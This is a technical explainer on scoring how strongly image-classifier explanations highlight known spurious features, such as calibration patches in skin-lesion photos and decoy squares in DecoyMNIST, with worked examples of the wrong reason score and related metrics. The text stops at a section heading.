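# Measuring how strongly model explanations highlight features known to be wrong

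## Right answers for wrong reasons, and how explanations show them

A neural network that classifies images learns from labelled examples. Ordinary training rewards the use of any feature that predicts the label, so the network may come to depend on one that accompanies the label in those examples but has no bearing on the question. Its answers can then be right for the wrong reason. To check for this, researchers use explanation methods, which assign each part of an input a number for its contribution to the model's output. They then measure how strongly the explanations highlight a feature that people have marked as one that should not affect the answer.

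The standard example comes from skin cancer diagnosis. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes an archive of close-up photographs of skin lesions, some of which show a coloured elliptical patch, used for colour calibration, beside the lesion. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) found patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones, so every lesion with a patch was benign. They trained VGG16, a widely used image network, on 80% of the photographs and pasted patches into malignant images from the remaining 20%. The network's sensitivity, the share of cancers it identifies, fell from 0.886 to 0.191, although the lesions were unchanged.

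In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known measure in this field, the wrong reason score (WR), which is the fraction of the marked area that an explanation highlights. They used the ISIC 2019 dataset, which has about 21,000 images in two classes, benign and malignant. The patches in these images suit such a measure because nobody planted them and the archive offers annotation masks for them. Each mask is a grid the size of the image, with ones where the patch lies and zeros elsewhere. Friedrich and colleagues note that the images show only Europeans with lighter skin, so results do not carry over to other skin tones, and that the images may contain other misleading features that nobody has marked.

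### What makes a feature wrong

A wrong feature, also called a shortcut, confounder or spurious signal, is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but that people judge should not decide the answer. Reliance is how much a model's output changes when someone adds, removes or alters that feature. A wrong feature can be in the data without a given model relying on it. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same distinction, treating a spurious correlation as a property of the data and using "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on one.

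Researchers often call such reliance "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. Hans had in fact learned to respond to slight changes in the questioner's face, and he failed when he could not see it. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) describe a modern counterpart in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*. They trained a network on a public collection of photographs, and the explanations for horse pictures highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner.

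In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed the machine-learning literature and found very few papers that used this definition. Researchers mostly judged a correlation by what it does in practice, and Bell and Wang sort their reasons for calling a feature wrong into four: the feature is irrelevant to the task, its correlation will not hold in new data, a person doing the same task would not use it, or using it causes social or ethical harm. The coloured patch is wrong on all four grounds, which is partly why it became a standard test.

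Other features count as wrong on some grounds but not on others. Bell and Wang point out that the brightness of the night and the range of the tide correlate only because the moon governs both, yet brightness would still predict the tide fairly well. In the 2024 survey's example of bird photographs, a lake in the background is a wrong feature if the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their bodies, but the model should use it if the task is to classify the birds by habitat. Even for skin lesions, deciding which features are wrong takes some judgement. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) counts rulers, ink markers, plasters, hairs and dark image corners as spurious in ISIC data, but also redness of the skin, which is a property of the patient rather than the photographer's equipment. An annotation mask records such a decision, so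 any score computed from the mask depends on it.

### Why test accuracy does not reveal the problem

Developers usually test a classifier on images that they held back from training. If the training and test images come from one source, the wrong feature predicts the label equally well in both sets, and a model that relies on it scores well on both. Delzer and Bender (2026) write in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that accuracy stays high through model selection and evaluation, then can drop sharply when the model is applied to data in which the feature is absent or distributed differently.

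In *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2025) trained a network on pictures of cats and dogs in which all the cats had dark fur and all the dogs had light fur. It classified 93.9% of test images correctly when the test set had the same bias, but only 45.8%, worse than chance, when the colours were reversed. A second network, trained on the original, unbiased pictures, reached 92.5% on the biased test set, so anyone who had only that set would have preferred the biased model.

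Real data seldom show such a sharp contrast. Friedrich and colleagues made two ISIC test sets with the same malignant images. Their uncorrected network reached 93.0% accuracy when the benign images contained patches and 88.4% when they did not. Nauta and colleagues measured a specificity (the share of benign lesions classified as benign) of 0.750 on the full test set and 0.537 without the patch images. But that gap overstates how much the network relies on the patches. After the team replaced the patches with artificial skin, the network still classified 78.8% of those images correctly, which suggests that patches tend to accompany lesions that are easy to recognise anyway. Leaving out the patch images therefore removes easy cases as well as the patches.

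A more basic obstacle is that one has to know what the wrong feature is to build a test set without it. Even a clear drop in accuracy is an average over many images, so it does not show whether fur colour decided the output for any one picture, as Penzel and Denzler observe.

### Saliency maps and how to compute them

Each explanation is for a single prediction. A saliency map, also called an attribution map, shows the explanation's numbers over the image, usually as colours, so that viewers can find the regions with high values. Five methods recur in this literature, and a pixel's number means something different in each.

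**Input gradients** are the derivatives of the model's output with respect to each input value. A large gradient at a pixel means that the output is highly sensitive to very small changes there. The method is fast. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) reports 0.000045 seconds per explanation on small digit images, against 1.54 seconds for LIME. The paper identifies the method's main weakness as gradients that can be close to zero, even for features that matter, when an input lies far from the model's decision boundary.

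Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input, often a black image, to the real image. It then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between that pixel's real and baseline values. The results add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two images. A pixel with the same value in both images receives zero, whatever its role, so the choice of baseline affects the explanation.

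Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, which produces coarse grids that each respond to some visual pattern. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, sums the weighted grids and keeps the positive values. Users then have to enlarge the result to the size of the image, and Friedrich and colleagues warn that this prevents a precise reading.

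**LIME** (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs only the model's outputs. It divides the image into regions of similar pixels, hides random subsets of these regions, records the output each time and fits a simple linear model to the results. Each region's weight in the linear model is its contribution to the output.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** starts from the output score and distributes it backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it, roughly in proportion to their contributions, until the shares reach the pixels. Different rules for dividing the shares produce different maps.

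"IG" stands for Integrated Gradients in most papers, but Friedrich et al. and Schramowski et al. use it for input gradients. Their "IG" results therefore concern the plain derivative and are not direct evidence about Integrated Gradients.

### DecoyMNIST

Nobody can list every feature that a network might use in photographs of skin, but a constructed dataset removes much of that doubt. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28×28 pixels. Ross and colleagues turned it into DecoyMNIST by adding a 4×4 grey square in a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the shade of the square is 255 − 25*y*, where *y* is the digit, so a 0 has a white square (255) and a 9 has a very dark one (30). In the test images, the shade is random. The square covers 16 of the 784 pixels, about 2% of the image, and its position is known exactly.

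Ross and colleagues trained a small network with two hidden layers on DecoyMNIST. It reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images, compared with 98% and 96% for the same network on ordinary MNIST. In one example, it classified a 7 as a 3, and both input gradients and LIME highlighted the square. Friedrich and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on DecoyMNIST that reached 99.9% training accuracy and 78.9% test accuracy, against 98.8% test accuracy without the squares. Both experiments construct the wrong feature in the same way, but test accuracy fell much further in the first, so a dataset's construction does not determine how much a particular model relies on the decoy. Friedrich and colleagues also added the squares to FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images in the same format. Test accuracy on this variant, DecoyFMNIST, was 58.3%, against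 89.1% without the squares.

Results on "Decoy MNIST" are not always comparable, because papers use different versions of the dataset. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) uses a version with a square in every corner. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) places the digit next to a simple colour feature that reveals the label and randomly swaps their positions, which makes the decoy harder to ignore.

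### Correcting a model through its explanations

Ross and colleagues built DecoyMNIST to test a remedy. If an explanation reports what the output depends on, then training the model to produce a different explanation should change the dependence as well. This is explanation-based correction: retraining a model with a penalty or reward on its explanations so that they avoid wrong features or favour right ones. Their version minimises

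$$
L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^{2} \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2 .
$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where *y* marks the correct class *k* of image *n* and *ŷ* is the model's probability for each class. The second term grows with the size of the input gradients at pixels that should not matter, which the annotation mask *A* marks with a 1 at each such pixel *d*. The third term keeps the network's weights θ small. Ross and colleagues advise choosing λ₁ so that the first two terms have a similar magnitude. If λ₁ is much too large, the model stops learning the task and guesses.

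Schramowski and colleagues used this idea in a loop they call explanatory interactive learning. The model makes a prediction, an explanation method produces a map, a person checks both and corrects either, and training continues with the corrections. The loop is meant for predictions that are right for the wrong reasons, which feedback on labels alone cannot fix because the label is already correct. Corrections can also be applied without a penalty, either by adding copies of the training images with random values in the marked region or by rewarding explanations that highlight the right region.

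Friedrich and colleagues wanted to compare six of these correction methods. Earlier work had judged corrections by the model's accuracy on test data without the wrong feature and by inspecting saliency maps. But most of the methods had similar accuracy on ISIC 2019, and inspecting maps is slow and hard to reproduce, so Friedrich and colleagues devised WR to measure what an inspector would look for in the maps.

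### The evidence available to a practitioner

Someone who suspects that a model relies on a particular wrong feature can therefore compute a score, inspect the explanation maps, or change the input. A score such as WR summarizes the maps for a whole test set in one number that other people can recompute. It requires a mask, covers only what the mask marks, and is no more reliable than the explanation method that produced the maps.

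Explanation maps can show features that the WR score misses. After Friedrich and colleagues corrected a network's reliance on the coloured patches, its maps highlighted the dark corners of some ISIC photographs. The researchers had no mask for this feature, so WR could not have detected it.

Researchers can measure a model's reliance on a feature directly, without an explanation method, by changing the input. Nauta and colleagues inserted and removed patches. Penzel and Denzler used an image-editing model to darken an animal's fur step by step while recording the classifier's output. It is difficult to change only one thing. Nauta and colleagues pasted a patch into 492 malignant test images but had to discard 131 of them because the patch covered part of the lesion.

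## Computing the wrong reason score

For one image, the wrong reason score is the number of highlighted pixels inside the annotation mask divided by the number of pixels in the mask. Friedrich and colleagues define it as

$$
\mathrm{WR}(X,M)=\frac{\mathrm{sum}\big(b_{\alpha}(\mathrm{norm}^{+}(\mathrm{expl}_{\theta}(X)))\circ M\big)}{\mathrm{sum}(M)} .
$$

Here *X* is the image, *M* is its annotation mask, and expl(*X*) is the map that an explanation method produces for a model with weights θ. The function norm⁺ sets negative values to zero and scales the others to the range 0 to 1. The function *b* then replaces each value above the threshold α with 1 and every other value with 0. The symbol ∘ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the sum includes only the 1s inside the mask.

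### From an image to a score

The calculation starts with the mask. For the ISIC photographs, Friedrich and colleagues used patch masks that Rieger and colleagues had published in 2020.

The next step is to choose which class to explain, since methods such as LIME and Grad-CAM can produce a separate map for each class (*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, 2024). Friedrich and colleagues don't specify the class for the WR score, but the predicted class is the natural choice. They describe WR as a measure of the explanation for a particular prediction, and their version of the interactive loop gives the predicted class to the explanation method. The choice matters most for images that the model misclassifies. When the network of Ross and colleagues mistook a 7 for a 3, the square was presumably evidence for 3 and against 7. A map for class 3 would then have positive values on the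 square, but a map for class 7 could have negative values there, which norm⁺ would erase.

The explanation method then produces the map. For a greyscale image, input gradients give one number per pixel. The ISIC images have three colour channels, so input gradients give three numbers per pixel. The mask has only one, so computing the score requires a rule for combining the three. If the values at a pixel are 0.6, −0.5 and 0.1, their sum is 0.2 and their maximum is 0.6. At a threshold of 0.275, the pixel is active if the rule takes the maximum but inactive if it takes the sum.

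If the map and the mask differ in size, one resizes the map to match the mask. One then sets the map's negative values to zero and scales the result to [0,1], most simply by dividing by the largest value. Friedrich and colleagues suggest setting α to the mean pixel value over all the maps in the test set. This mean has to come from the normalised maps so that α is on the same scale as the pixel values. Finally, for each image, one counts the map pixels inside the mask that exceed α and divides by the size of the mask.

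Friedrich and colleagues average these scores over all test images that contain the wrong feature. For ISIC, WR and the main accuracy figure therefore come from different images, and WR covers only explanations of benign images. They trained each model five times and report the mean score with its standard deviation.

They also leave out images for which the method yields no explanation. One likely case is a map with no positive values, because it has no positive maximum to divide by. Suppose that 80 of 100 images score 0.5 and the other 20 have blank maps. The average is 0.5 without the blank maps and 0.4 if they count as zeros. A retrained model may produce more blank maps than the original did, so a comparison between the two should include the number of images excluded for each.

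### A worked example

A map of 16 pixels is small enough to check by hand. The mask covers the 2×2 block at the top right, shown in bold:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}
0 & 0.1 & \mathbf{0.9} & \mathbf{0.3}\\
0 & 0.2 & \mathbf{0.3} & \mathbf{-0.5}\\
0.4 & 1.0 & 0.2 & 0\\
0.3 & 0.6 & 0.1 & 0
\end{pmatrix}
$$

Clipping turns −0.5 into 0. The largest value is already 1.0, so scaling changes nothing. The clipped values add up to 4.4, so their mean is 4.4/16 = 0.275, which would be α if this were the only image in the test set. Three of the four pixels in the mask exceed α (0.9, 0.3 and 0.3), so WR = 3/4.

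The score depends on how many pixels exceed the threshold, not on how far they exceed it. If the 0.9 in the mask fell to 0.28 and α stayed the same, WR would still be 3/4, although the mask would contain much less attribution. The mass share, which the next section covers, uses the amount of attribution instead.

Clipping treats the −0.5 the same as an empty pixel, even though it has the second-largest magnitude in the mask. Taking absolute values instead would raise the mean to 0.306, which would make the −0.5 active and both 0.3s inactive, and the score would be 2/4. For methods that divide the output among the pixels, such as LIME, a negative value is evidence against the explained class, so it makes sense to leave it out of a measure of evidence for that class.

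The sign of an input gradient indicates whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the class score. In DecoyMNIST, a very dark square accompanies the digit 9. If a network relies heavily on this square to recognize a 9, brightening the square lowers its score for 9. The gradients on the square are therefore negative, and norm⁺ removes them despite the network's reliance on the square. The penalty of Ross and colleagues squares the gradients, so it applies to both signs. A WR score computed from the same gradients can therefore miss part of what the penalty suppresses.

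Explaining the other class can also change the result. In a two-class model the probabilities add up to 1, so the gradient of one probability is the negative of the gradient of the other. If the worked map shows the gradients for one class, the map for the other has the same numbers with opposite signs. The only positive value in the mask is then 0.5, and WR is 1/4.

### How the threshold changes the score

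Raising α from 0.275 to 0.35 excludes both pixels with value 0.3, so WR falls from 3/4 to 1/4. Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.9 gives 1/4, and any threshold below 0.3 gives 3/4. Small changes in α thus have no effect until α crosses a value that several pixels share. At exactly α = 0.3, the strict comparison used by Friedrich and colleagues gives 1/4, whereas code that also counts values equal to the threshold gives 3/4. Such ties are common with LIME, which assigns the same weight to every pixel in a region.

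Since α is a mean over maps, it also depends on what the model highlights outside the mask. Suppose retraining leaves the values in the mask unchanged but raises three pixels at the lower left from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6 to 1.0. The mean rises to 0.381. If the retrained model gets its own threshold, its WR is 1/4, and a reader might conclude that retraining made the wrong feature less prominent. With the original model's threshold of 0.275, WR is still 3/4.

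Either convention is defensible. A separate threshold for each model measures how prominent the masked pixels are among everything that the model's maps highlight. A common threshold applies the same normalised cut-off to both models. Readers need to know which convention was used to interpret a difference between two models, but Friedrich and colleagues do not specify it. Computing WR at several thresholds and plotting the results would show whether the difference depends on the choice of threshold.

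### Mask size and patch size

Changing the mask can change WR even when the map and threshold stay the same. If the mask covers the whole top half of the worked map, it contains eight pixels, of which the same three are active, so WR is 3/8. If it covers only the top row of the original block, it contains two pixels, both active, so WR is 1.

A mask that is too large lowers the score because it includes pixels outside the wrong feature. Suppose all 16 pixels of the square in a DecoyMNIST image are active and the pixels around it are not. An exact mask gives a WR of 1. A mask that extends one pixel too far on the two sides facing the interior of the image covers 25 pixels and gives 16/25, or 0.64. Hand-drawn outlines of patches on photographs can easily be too wide, and the score drops proportionally more for small patches. A mask that is too small can miss highlights along the edge of the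 feature.

The formula scores each image and then averages the scores, so small patches carry as much weight as large ones. Suppose that one photograph has a patch of 1,000 pixels, all active, and another has a patch of 9,000 pixels, none active. Their mean WR is 0.5. Dividing the total number of active pixels by the total masked area would instead give 0.1, although both quantities could be described as the fraction of the masked area that the explanations highlight.

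### One extreme pixel can hide the rest

If the 1.0 outside the mask becomes 10, scaling divides every value by 10 and reduces the mask's values to 0.09, 0.03, 0.03 and 0. If α stays at 0.275, WR is 0, although the unscaled values in the mask have not changed. Recomputing α from this map alone lowers it to 0.084, which makes the 0.09 active again and gives a WR of 1/4. If α were averaged over thousands of maps, a single unusual image would hardly change it, so the score for that image would be close to the fixed-threshold result.

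Dividing by the maximum makes WR sensitive to isolated spikes in a map. Dividing by a high percentile instead, and capping larger values at 1, would limit the effect, but the scores would no longer be comparable with published ones.

Scaling also removes information about the overall strength of an explanation. If every value in the worked map were a hundred times smaller, scaling would restore the original numbers and WR would still be 3/4. This helps when comparing methods whose outputs have different units, but it is a drawback if retraining has weakened the model's response to every part of the image, because the score would not reflect the change.

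The score also depends on whether one scales each map by its own maximum or all maps by a common maximum, and Friedrich and colleagues do not say which they did. For example, if one image has the worked map and another has the same pattern at a tenth of the strength, both score 3/4 when each map is scaled by its own maximum. With a common maximum of 1.0, the mean over both maps is 0.151. The stronger map still scores 3/4, but the weaker one scores 0 because none of its pixels exceeds 0.1, which is below the mean. The average score is then 3/8.

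### Resizing coarse maps

Enlarging a coarse Grad-CAM map to the size of the mask can also change the score. To see the effect, replace each 2×2 block of the clipped worked map by its average:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}
0.075 & \mathbf{0.375}\\
0.575 & 0.075
\end{pmatrix}
$$

The mean is still 0.275, and the block in the mask exceeds it. Enlarging this coarse map to 4×4 by copying each value into four pixels makes the whole mask active, so WR rises from 3/4 to 1. If the mask fits exactly into one cell, copying can only give a WR of 0 or 1. Smoother interpolation blends neighbouring cells, so pixels near a cell's edge can fall on either side of the threshold.

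*One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting, 2023) describes its DecoyMNIST network in enough detail to estimate how coarse the Grad-CAM maps are (XIL stands for explanatory interactive learning, the correction loop described above). The network has two convolutional layers with 5×5 filters and no padding, each followed by a pooling layer. If pooling halves the width, as it usually does, a 28×28 image becomes an 8×8 grid at the second convolutional layer. Stretched over the image, each cell is 3.5 pixels wide, so the 4×4 square is only slightly larger than one cell, and the Grad-CAM score for an image depends largely on that one cell's value.

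That number depends on much more than the square. In such a network, each cell of the 8×8 grid responds to a 14×14-pixel window, and a corner cell's window covers a quarter of the image. The square occupies 16 of those 196 pixels. Part of the digit often lies in the same quarter and could cause a high value, which the enlarged map then places on the square. A high Grad-CAM score on DecoyMNIST is therefore weaker evidence about the square than a high score from a method that works pixel by pixel.

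For ISIC, Friedrich and colleagues resized the photographs to 299×299 pixels. VGG16 halves the width four times before its last group of convolutional layers, which leaves a grid about 18 cells wide, with each cell about 17 image pixels across. Large patches span several cells, so the problem is less severe for them, but a patch's outline is still far sharper in the mask than in the map.

LIME needs no enlargement, but its regions have a similar effect. If the region that contains the square also includes some background, LIME gives the whole region one weight. The square is then either entirely active or entirely inactive, and the average WR is the share of images in which that region exceeds the threshold. Dividing the image into regions differently can change the score even when the model stays the same.

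### The chance level

A WR of 3/4 is less striking when much of the rest of the map is also active. In the worked example, seven of the 16 pixels exceed the threshold, so a mask of randomly chosen pixels would score 7/16, or about 0.44, on average. Outside the mask, four of the 12 pixels are active, or about 0.33. The proportion of active pixels is therefore more than twice as high inside the mask as outside it.

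Some of the variations above look different once the outside rate stands beside the score:

| Change to the worked example | WR | Share active outside the mask |
|---|---|---|
| None (α = 0.275) | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/12 = 0.33 |
| α = 0.35 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/12 = 0.25 |
| Mask covers the top half | 3/8 = 0.38 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| The 1.0 becomes 10, α = 0.275 | 0/4 = 0 | 1/12 = 0.08 |
| The 1.0 becomes 10, α = 0.084 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/12 = 0.08 |

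At α = 0.35, the mask is exactly as active as the area outside it. The wider mask is less active than the area outside it. In the last row, the mask is three times as active as the area outside it, but WR is the same as in the second row.

When α is set to the mean, the share of active pixels depends on how the map's values are distributed. In a 16-pixel map, only one pixel exceeds the mean if one is bright and the rest are empty, but 15 do if 15 are equally bright and one is empty. Concentrated maps therefore tend to give low scores and diffuse maps high ones, wherever the mask is.

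Even pure noise produces a substantial score. Suppose each pixel's value is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. Clipping sets half of the pixels to zero. The mean after clipping is about 0.4 standard deviations, and about 34.5% of all pixels exceed it. The expected WR is therefore about 0.345 for a mask of any size in any position.

Published WR scores alone do not show which explanation method highlights the decoy square most distinctly, because that also depends on the share of pixels active outside the square. For the uncorrected DecoyMNIST network, *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* reports a WR of 23.1% with input gradients, 38.7% with Grad-CAM, 41.3% with Integrated Gradients and 59.8% with LIME. The network is the same in each case, so the differences come from the explanation methods. The score for input gradients is below the level for random noise, but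 the gradients may still single out the square. If only 5% of pixels elsewhere were active, 23.1% would be a clear signal. LIME's 59.8% would mean little if its maps were about 60% active everywhere.

A random set of pixels is also a rather weak comparison, because active pixels tend to cluster. The 2×2 mask fits in nine positions on the worked map. Its actual position scores 3/4, but the bottom-left block scores 1. Four pixels picked at random would include at least three active ones 19% of the time. Averaging over many images removes such accidents, but not a method's general tendency to highlight certain parts of an image, such as its edges.

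Only one corner of each DecoyMNIST image contains a square, so the other three can serve as a simple control for position. Friedrich and colleagues drew a 5×3 rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom rows, where it touches neither the digit nor the square. They used it as deliberately useless feedback for retraining, but one could also compute WR for it and compare the result with the score for the square.

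These controls are too easy for Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. The empty parts of an MNIST image are black, so the method assigns them exactly zero attribution, and any visible object in a corner would stand out. A more demanding control is a second network trained on images without squares. Its WR on images with squares would show how strongly the method highlights a square that the network was not trained to use. Friedrich and colleagues trained such a network to compare accuracies, but they reported WR only for networks trained on images with squares.

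### Reading scores of 0 and 1

Friedrich and colleagues interpret a WR of 1 as a sign that the model relies on the wrong feature and, if accuracy is also high, as Clever Hans behaviour. However, a map that is active almost everywhere gives a score of 1 to almost any mask, so a WR of 1 can also arise by chance.

They are more careful about a score of 0, which means that no pixel in the mask exceeds the threshold. They warn that this does not show that the model uses the right reason. The model may rely on an unmarked feature, such as the dark corners of the ISIC photographs. A score of 0 also does not mean that the masked region has no attribution. The region may contain many values just below the threshold, negative values that clipping has removed, or strong values that one extreme pixel elsewhere has scaled down.

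For these reasons, the score is more useful for comparing models than as an absolute measure. Friedrich and colleagues use it this way, reasoning that a model retrained to avoid the wrong feature should at least score lower than the original. The comparison is informative only if the mask, images, explanation method and threshold rule are the same for both models.

### What to report with a score

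The definition leaves several choices to the person who computes the score. The table lists them with the information that the 2022 paper provides.

| Choice | Friedrich and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Mask | The grey square in DecoyMNIST; existing patch masks for ISIC |
| Images in the average | Test images that contain the wrong feature, except those without an explanation |
| Class explained | Open; the predicted class is the likely reading |
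| Colour channels | Open |
| Resizing | The map takes the size of the mask; interpolation method open |
| Negative values | Set to zero |
| Scaling | To [0,1]; open whether by image or over the whole test set |
| Threshold | Strictly greater than α, which can be the pixel mean over test-set maps; open whether each model has its own α |
| Repeated training | Five runs, with mean and standard deviation |

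A report should state the choice made for every row, the numerical value of α, the number of images in the average, the number excluded, and the share of active pixels outside the mask. Each explanation method also has its own settings. Integrated Gradients needs a baseline, Grad-CAM needs a layer, and LIME needs a way of dividing the image into regions and a number of random samples. LIME's results also vary between runs unless the random seed is fixed.

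Friedrich and colleagues have published their code and archived a copy on Zenodo, a public repository for research data. Anyone trying to reproduce their figures should take unspecified settings from that code rather than guess them. The 2023 paper links to a separate branch named "extended", so a replication should also state which branch and version it used.

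## Other measures and what each one answers

WR measures how much of the marked area an explanation highlights. Other measures capture how much of the explanation lies on the wrong feature, or whether the wrong feature is the most prominent part of the map. They can lead to different conclusions from WR, even for the same map and mask.

### Six measures on one map

The 4×4 map from the previous section had a WR of 3/4. Let *a* be the value of a pixel after clipping, *M* the set of pixels in the mask and *A* the set of active pixels. The mass share is the fraction of all attribution in the map that falls inside the mask:

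$$
\text{mass share}=\frac{\sum_{p\in M}a_p}{\sum_{p}a_p}.
$$

The clipped values add up to 1.5 inside the mask and 4.4 overall, so the mass share is 0.34. With absolute values it is 2.0/4.9, or 0.41, because the −0.5 counts as 0.5. Adding the signed values gives 1.0/3.9, or 0.26, but positive and negative values can cancel, and the result can be negative or exceed 1.

The mass share needs no threshold, and multiplying a whole map by a constant does not change it, so it avoids two of the choices that Friedrich and colleagues left open for WR. Extreme values still affect it. If the 1.0 outside the mask becomes 10, the mass share falls to 1.5/13.4, or 0.11.

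A large patch contains a large share of the attribution in almost any map. Dividing the mass share by the share of the image that the mask covers corrects for this. In the example, 0.34/0.25 = 1.36, so the average pixel in the mask has 36% more attribution than the average pixel in the whole map. The highest possible ratio is 1 divided by the area share, which is 49 for the square in DecoyMNIST but 4 for a patch that covers a quarter of a photograph. Images with small patches can therefore dominate an average of these ratios.

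The top-*k* share is the fraction of the *k* highest pixels that lie in the mask, where *k* is the number of pixels in the mask. The four highest values in the example are 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and only the 0.9 is in the mask, so the share is 1/4. Because only the order of the pixels matters, it would still be 1/4 if the 1.0 became 10. The pointing game uses only the highest pixel. The 1.0 lies outside the mask, so this map counts as a miss and scores 0. Over a test set, the score is the proportion of hits.

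Intersection over union compares the active pixels with the mask:

$$
\text{intersection over union}=\frac{|A\cap M|}{|A\cup M|}.
$$

Three pixels are both active and in the mask, and eight are active, in the mask, or both, so the intersection over union is 3/8. The related Dice score divides twice the intersection by the sum of the sizes of the two sets, giving 6/11, or 0.55. Both scores fall when more pixels outside the mask are active, but WR does not. In classifier evaluation, WR is called recall. The corresponding precision, the fraction of active pixels that lie in the mask, is 3/7.

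| Measure | What it measures | Worked map | Average for four random pixels as the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| WR | How much of the marked area the map highlights | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Mass share | How much of the attribution lies in the marked area | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Mass share / area share | How concentrated attribution is in the marked area | 1.36 | 1 |
| Top-*k* share | How many of the highest pixels are marked | 0.25 | 0.25 |
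| Pointing game | Whether the highest pixel is marked | 0 | 0.25 |
| Intersection over union | How closely the highlighted and marked areas coincide | 0.38 | 0.20 |

The results differ because the mask contains one high value and two values of 0.3, which barely exceed the threshold of 0.275. WR counts all three equally, but the 0.3s add little to the mass share and are too low to rank among the top four pixels. So most of the mask is highlighted, but it does not dominate the map. The top four pixels include no more of the mask than four randomly chosen pixels would on average.

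### Measures designed for finding objects

Most of these measures come from research on whether explanations highlight the labeled object in an image. The mass share is also called relevance mass accuracy or energy pointing, and the top-*k* share is also called relevance rank accuracy.

An early measure of this kind already addressed reliance on the wrong part of an image. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, wanted to know how much classifiers depend on an object's surroundings. They used layer-wise relevance propagation and divided the average relevance outside the object's bounding box by the average relevance inside it:

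$$
\mu=\frac{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{q\in P_{\text{out}}}R_q}{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{p\in P_{\text{in}}}R_p}.
$$

A high μ means the explanation highlights mostly context. If the worked example's mask were such a box, μ would be (2.9/12)/(1.5/4), or 0.64.

Bach and colleagues compared a neural network with an older type of classifier, based on Fisher vectors, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs with 20 object classes. The older classifier generally had higher ratios, especially for boats and aeroplanes, where its maps highlighted water and sky. For horses, it relied largely on a copyright tag in the bottom-left corner, although its average precision was almost the same as the network's (80.5% against 81.6%).

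The ratio does not distinguish such a tag from grass, because both lie outside the box. If the horse filled the frame, the tag would fall inside the box and count as part of the object. Bach and colleagues mention a similar problem with slim objects photographed at an angle, such as an aeroplane taking off, whose boxes contain a lot of background. A mask of the tag avoids both problems, but someone has to discover the tag first.

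Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. They gave each explanation method the name of an object in the image, checked whether the highest-scoring pixel fell on an object of that kind, and averaged the hit rates over the classes. The score does not depend on whether the network classified the image correctly, and an explanation does not have to cover the whole object. They also widened each object's area by 15 pixels to be fair to methods with coarse maps. That margin would be far too generous for small images, because around a corner square in DecoyMNIST it would make 46% of the image count as a hit.

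Zhang and colleagues included a baseline that always points at the centre of the image and uses neither the network nor the image's contents. It scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007, because photographers tend to centre their subjects. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored slightly lower, at 68.1%, with one of the networks. On images with smaller objects and at least one object of another class, the baseline's score fell to 42.6%.

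### The same methods in a different order

The choice of measure can decide which explanation method appears best. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of their own method on one network. The contrastive version, which subtracts the evidence against a class from the evidence for it, scored 85.1% in the pointing game on PASCAL VOC 2007, against 79.3% for the plain version. But it was worse at drawing a box around the main object in ImageNet photographs, failing on 57.0% of images, against 38.7% for the plain version. The contrastive maps usually highlighted only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough to point to the object but not to draw a box around it.

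Zhang and colleagues drew the boxes by thresholding each map at a multiple of its mean, and they tuned the multiple separately for each explanation method. The best multiples ranged from 0 to 5, so a threshold at the mean itself, as Friedrich and colleagues suggest for WR, may suit some methods much better than others.

A similar reversal appears in a test on video classifiers in *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026). The test compared the READ method with MambaLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for the same type of network, on the same 300 clips, in which boxes mark hands and objects. MambaLRP's highest value fell inside a box in 90% of frames, against 81% for READ, but READ had the larger mass share, 0.86 against 0.81. Random maps had a mass share of 0.49, which suggests that the boxes cover about half of the picture. Both methods' mass shares were therefore about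 1.7 times that of random maps.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Unifying VXAI* that there are no standard protocols for evaluating explanations and no consensus on metrics. They collected 362 publications on such metrics and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. The 30 earlier reviews in their comparison differ widely in scope. Those that list metrics include between 6 and 86, under varying headings such as faithfulness, robustness, complexity and localisation. Because researchers have so many measures to choose from, a result is more convincing if they chose the measure before they saw the scores.

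### When the mask marks the wrong feature

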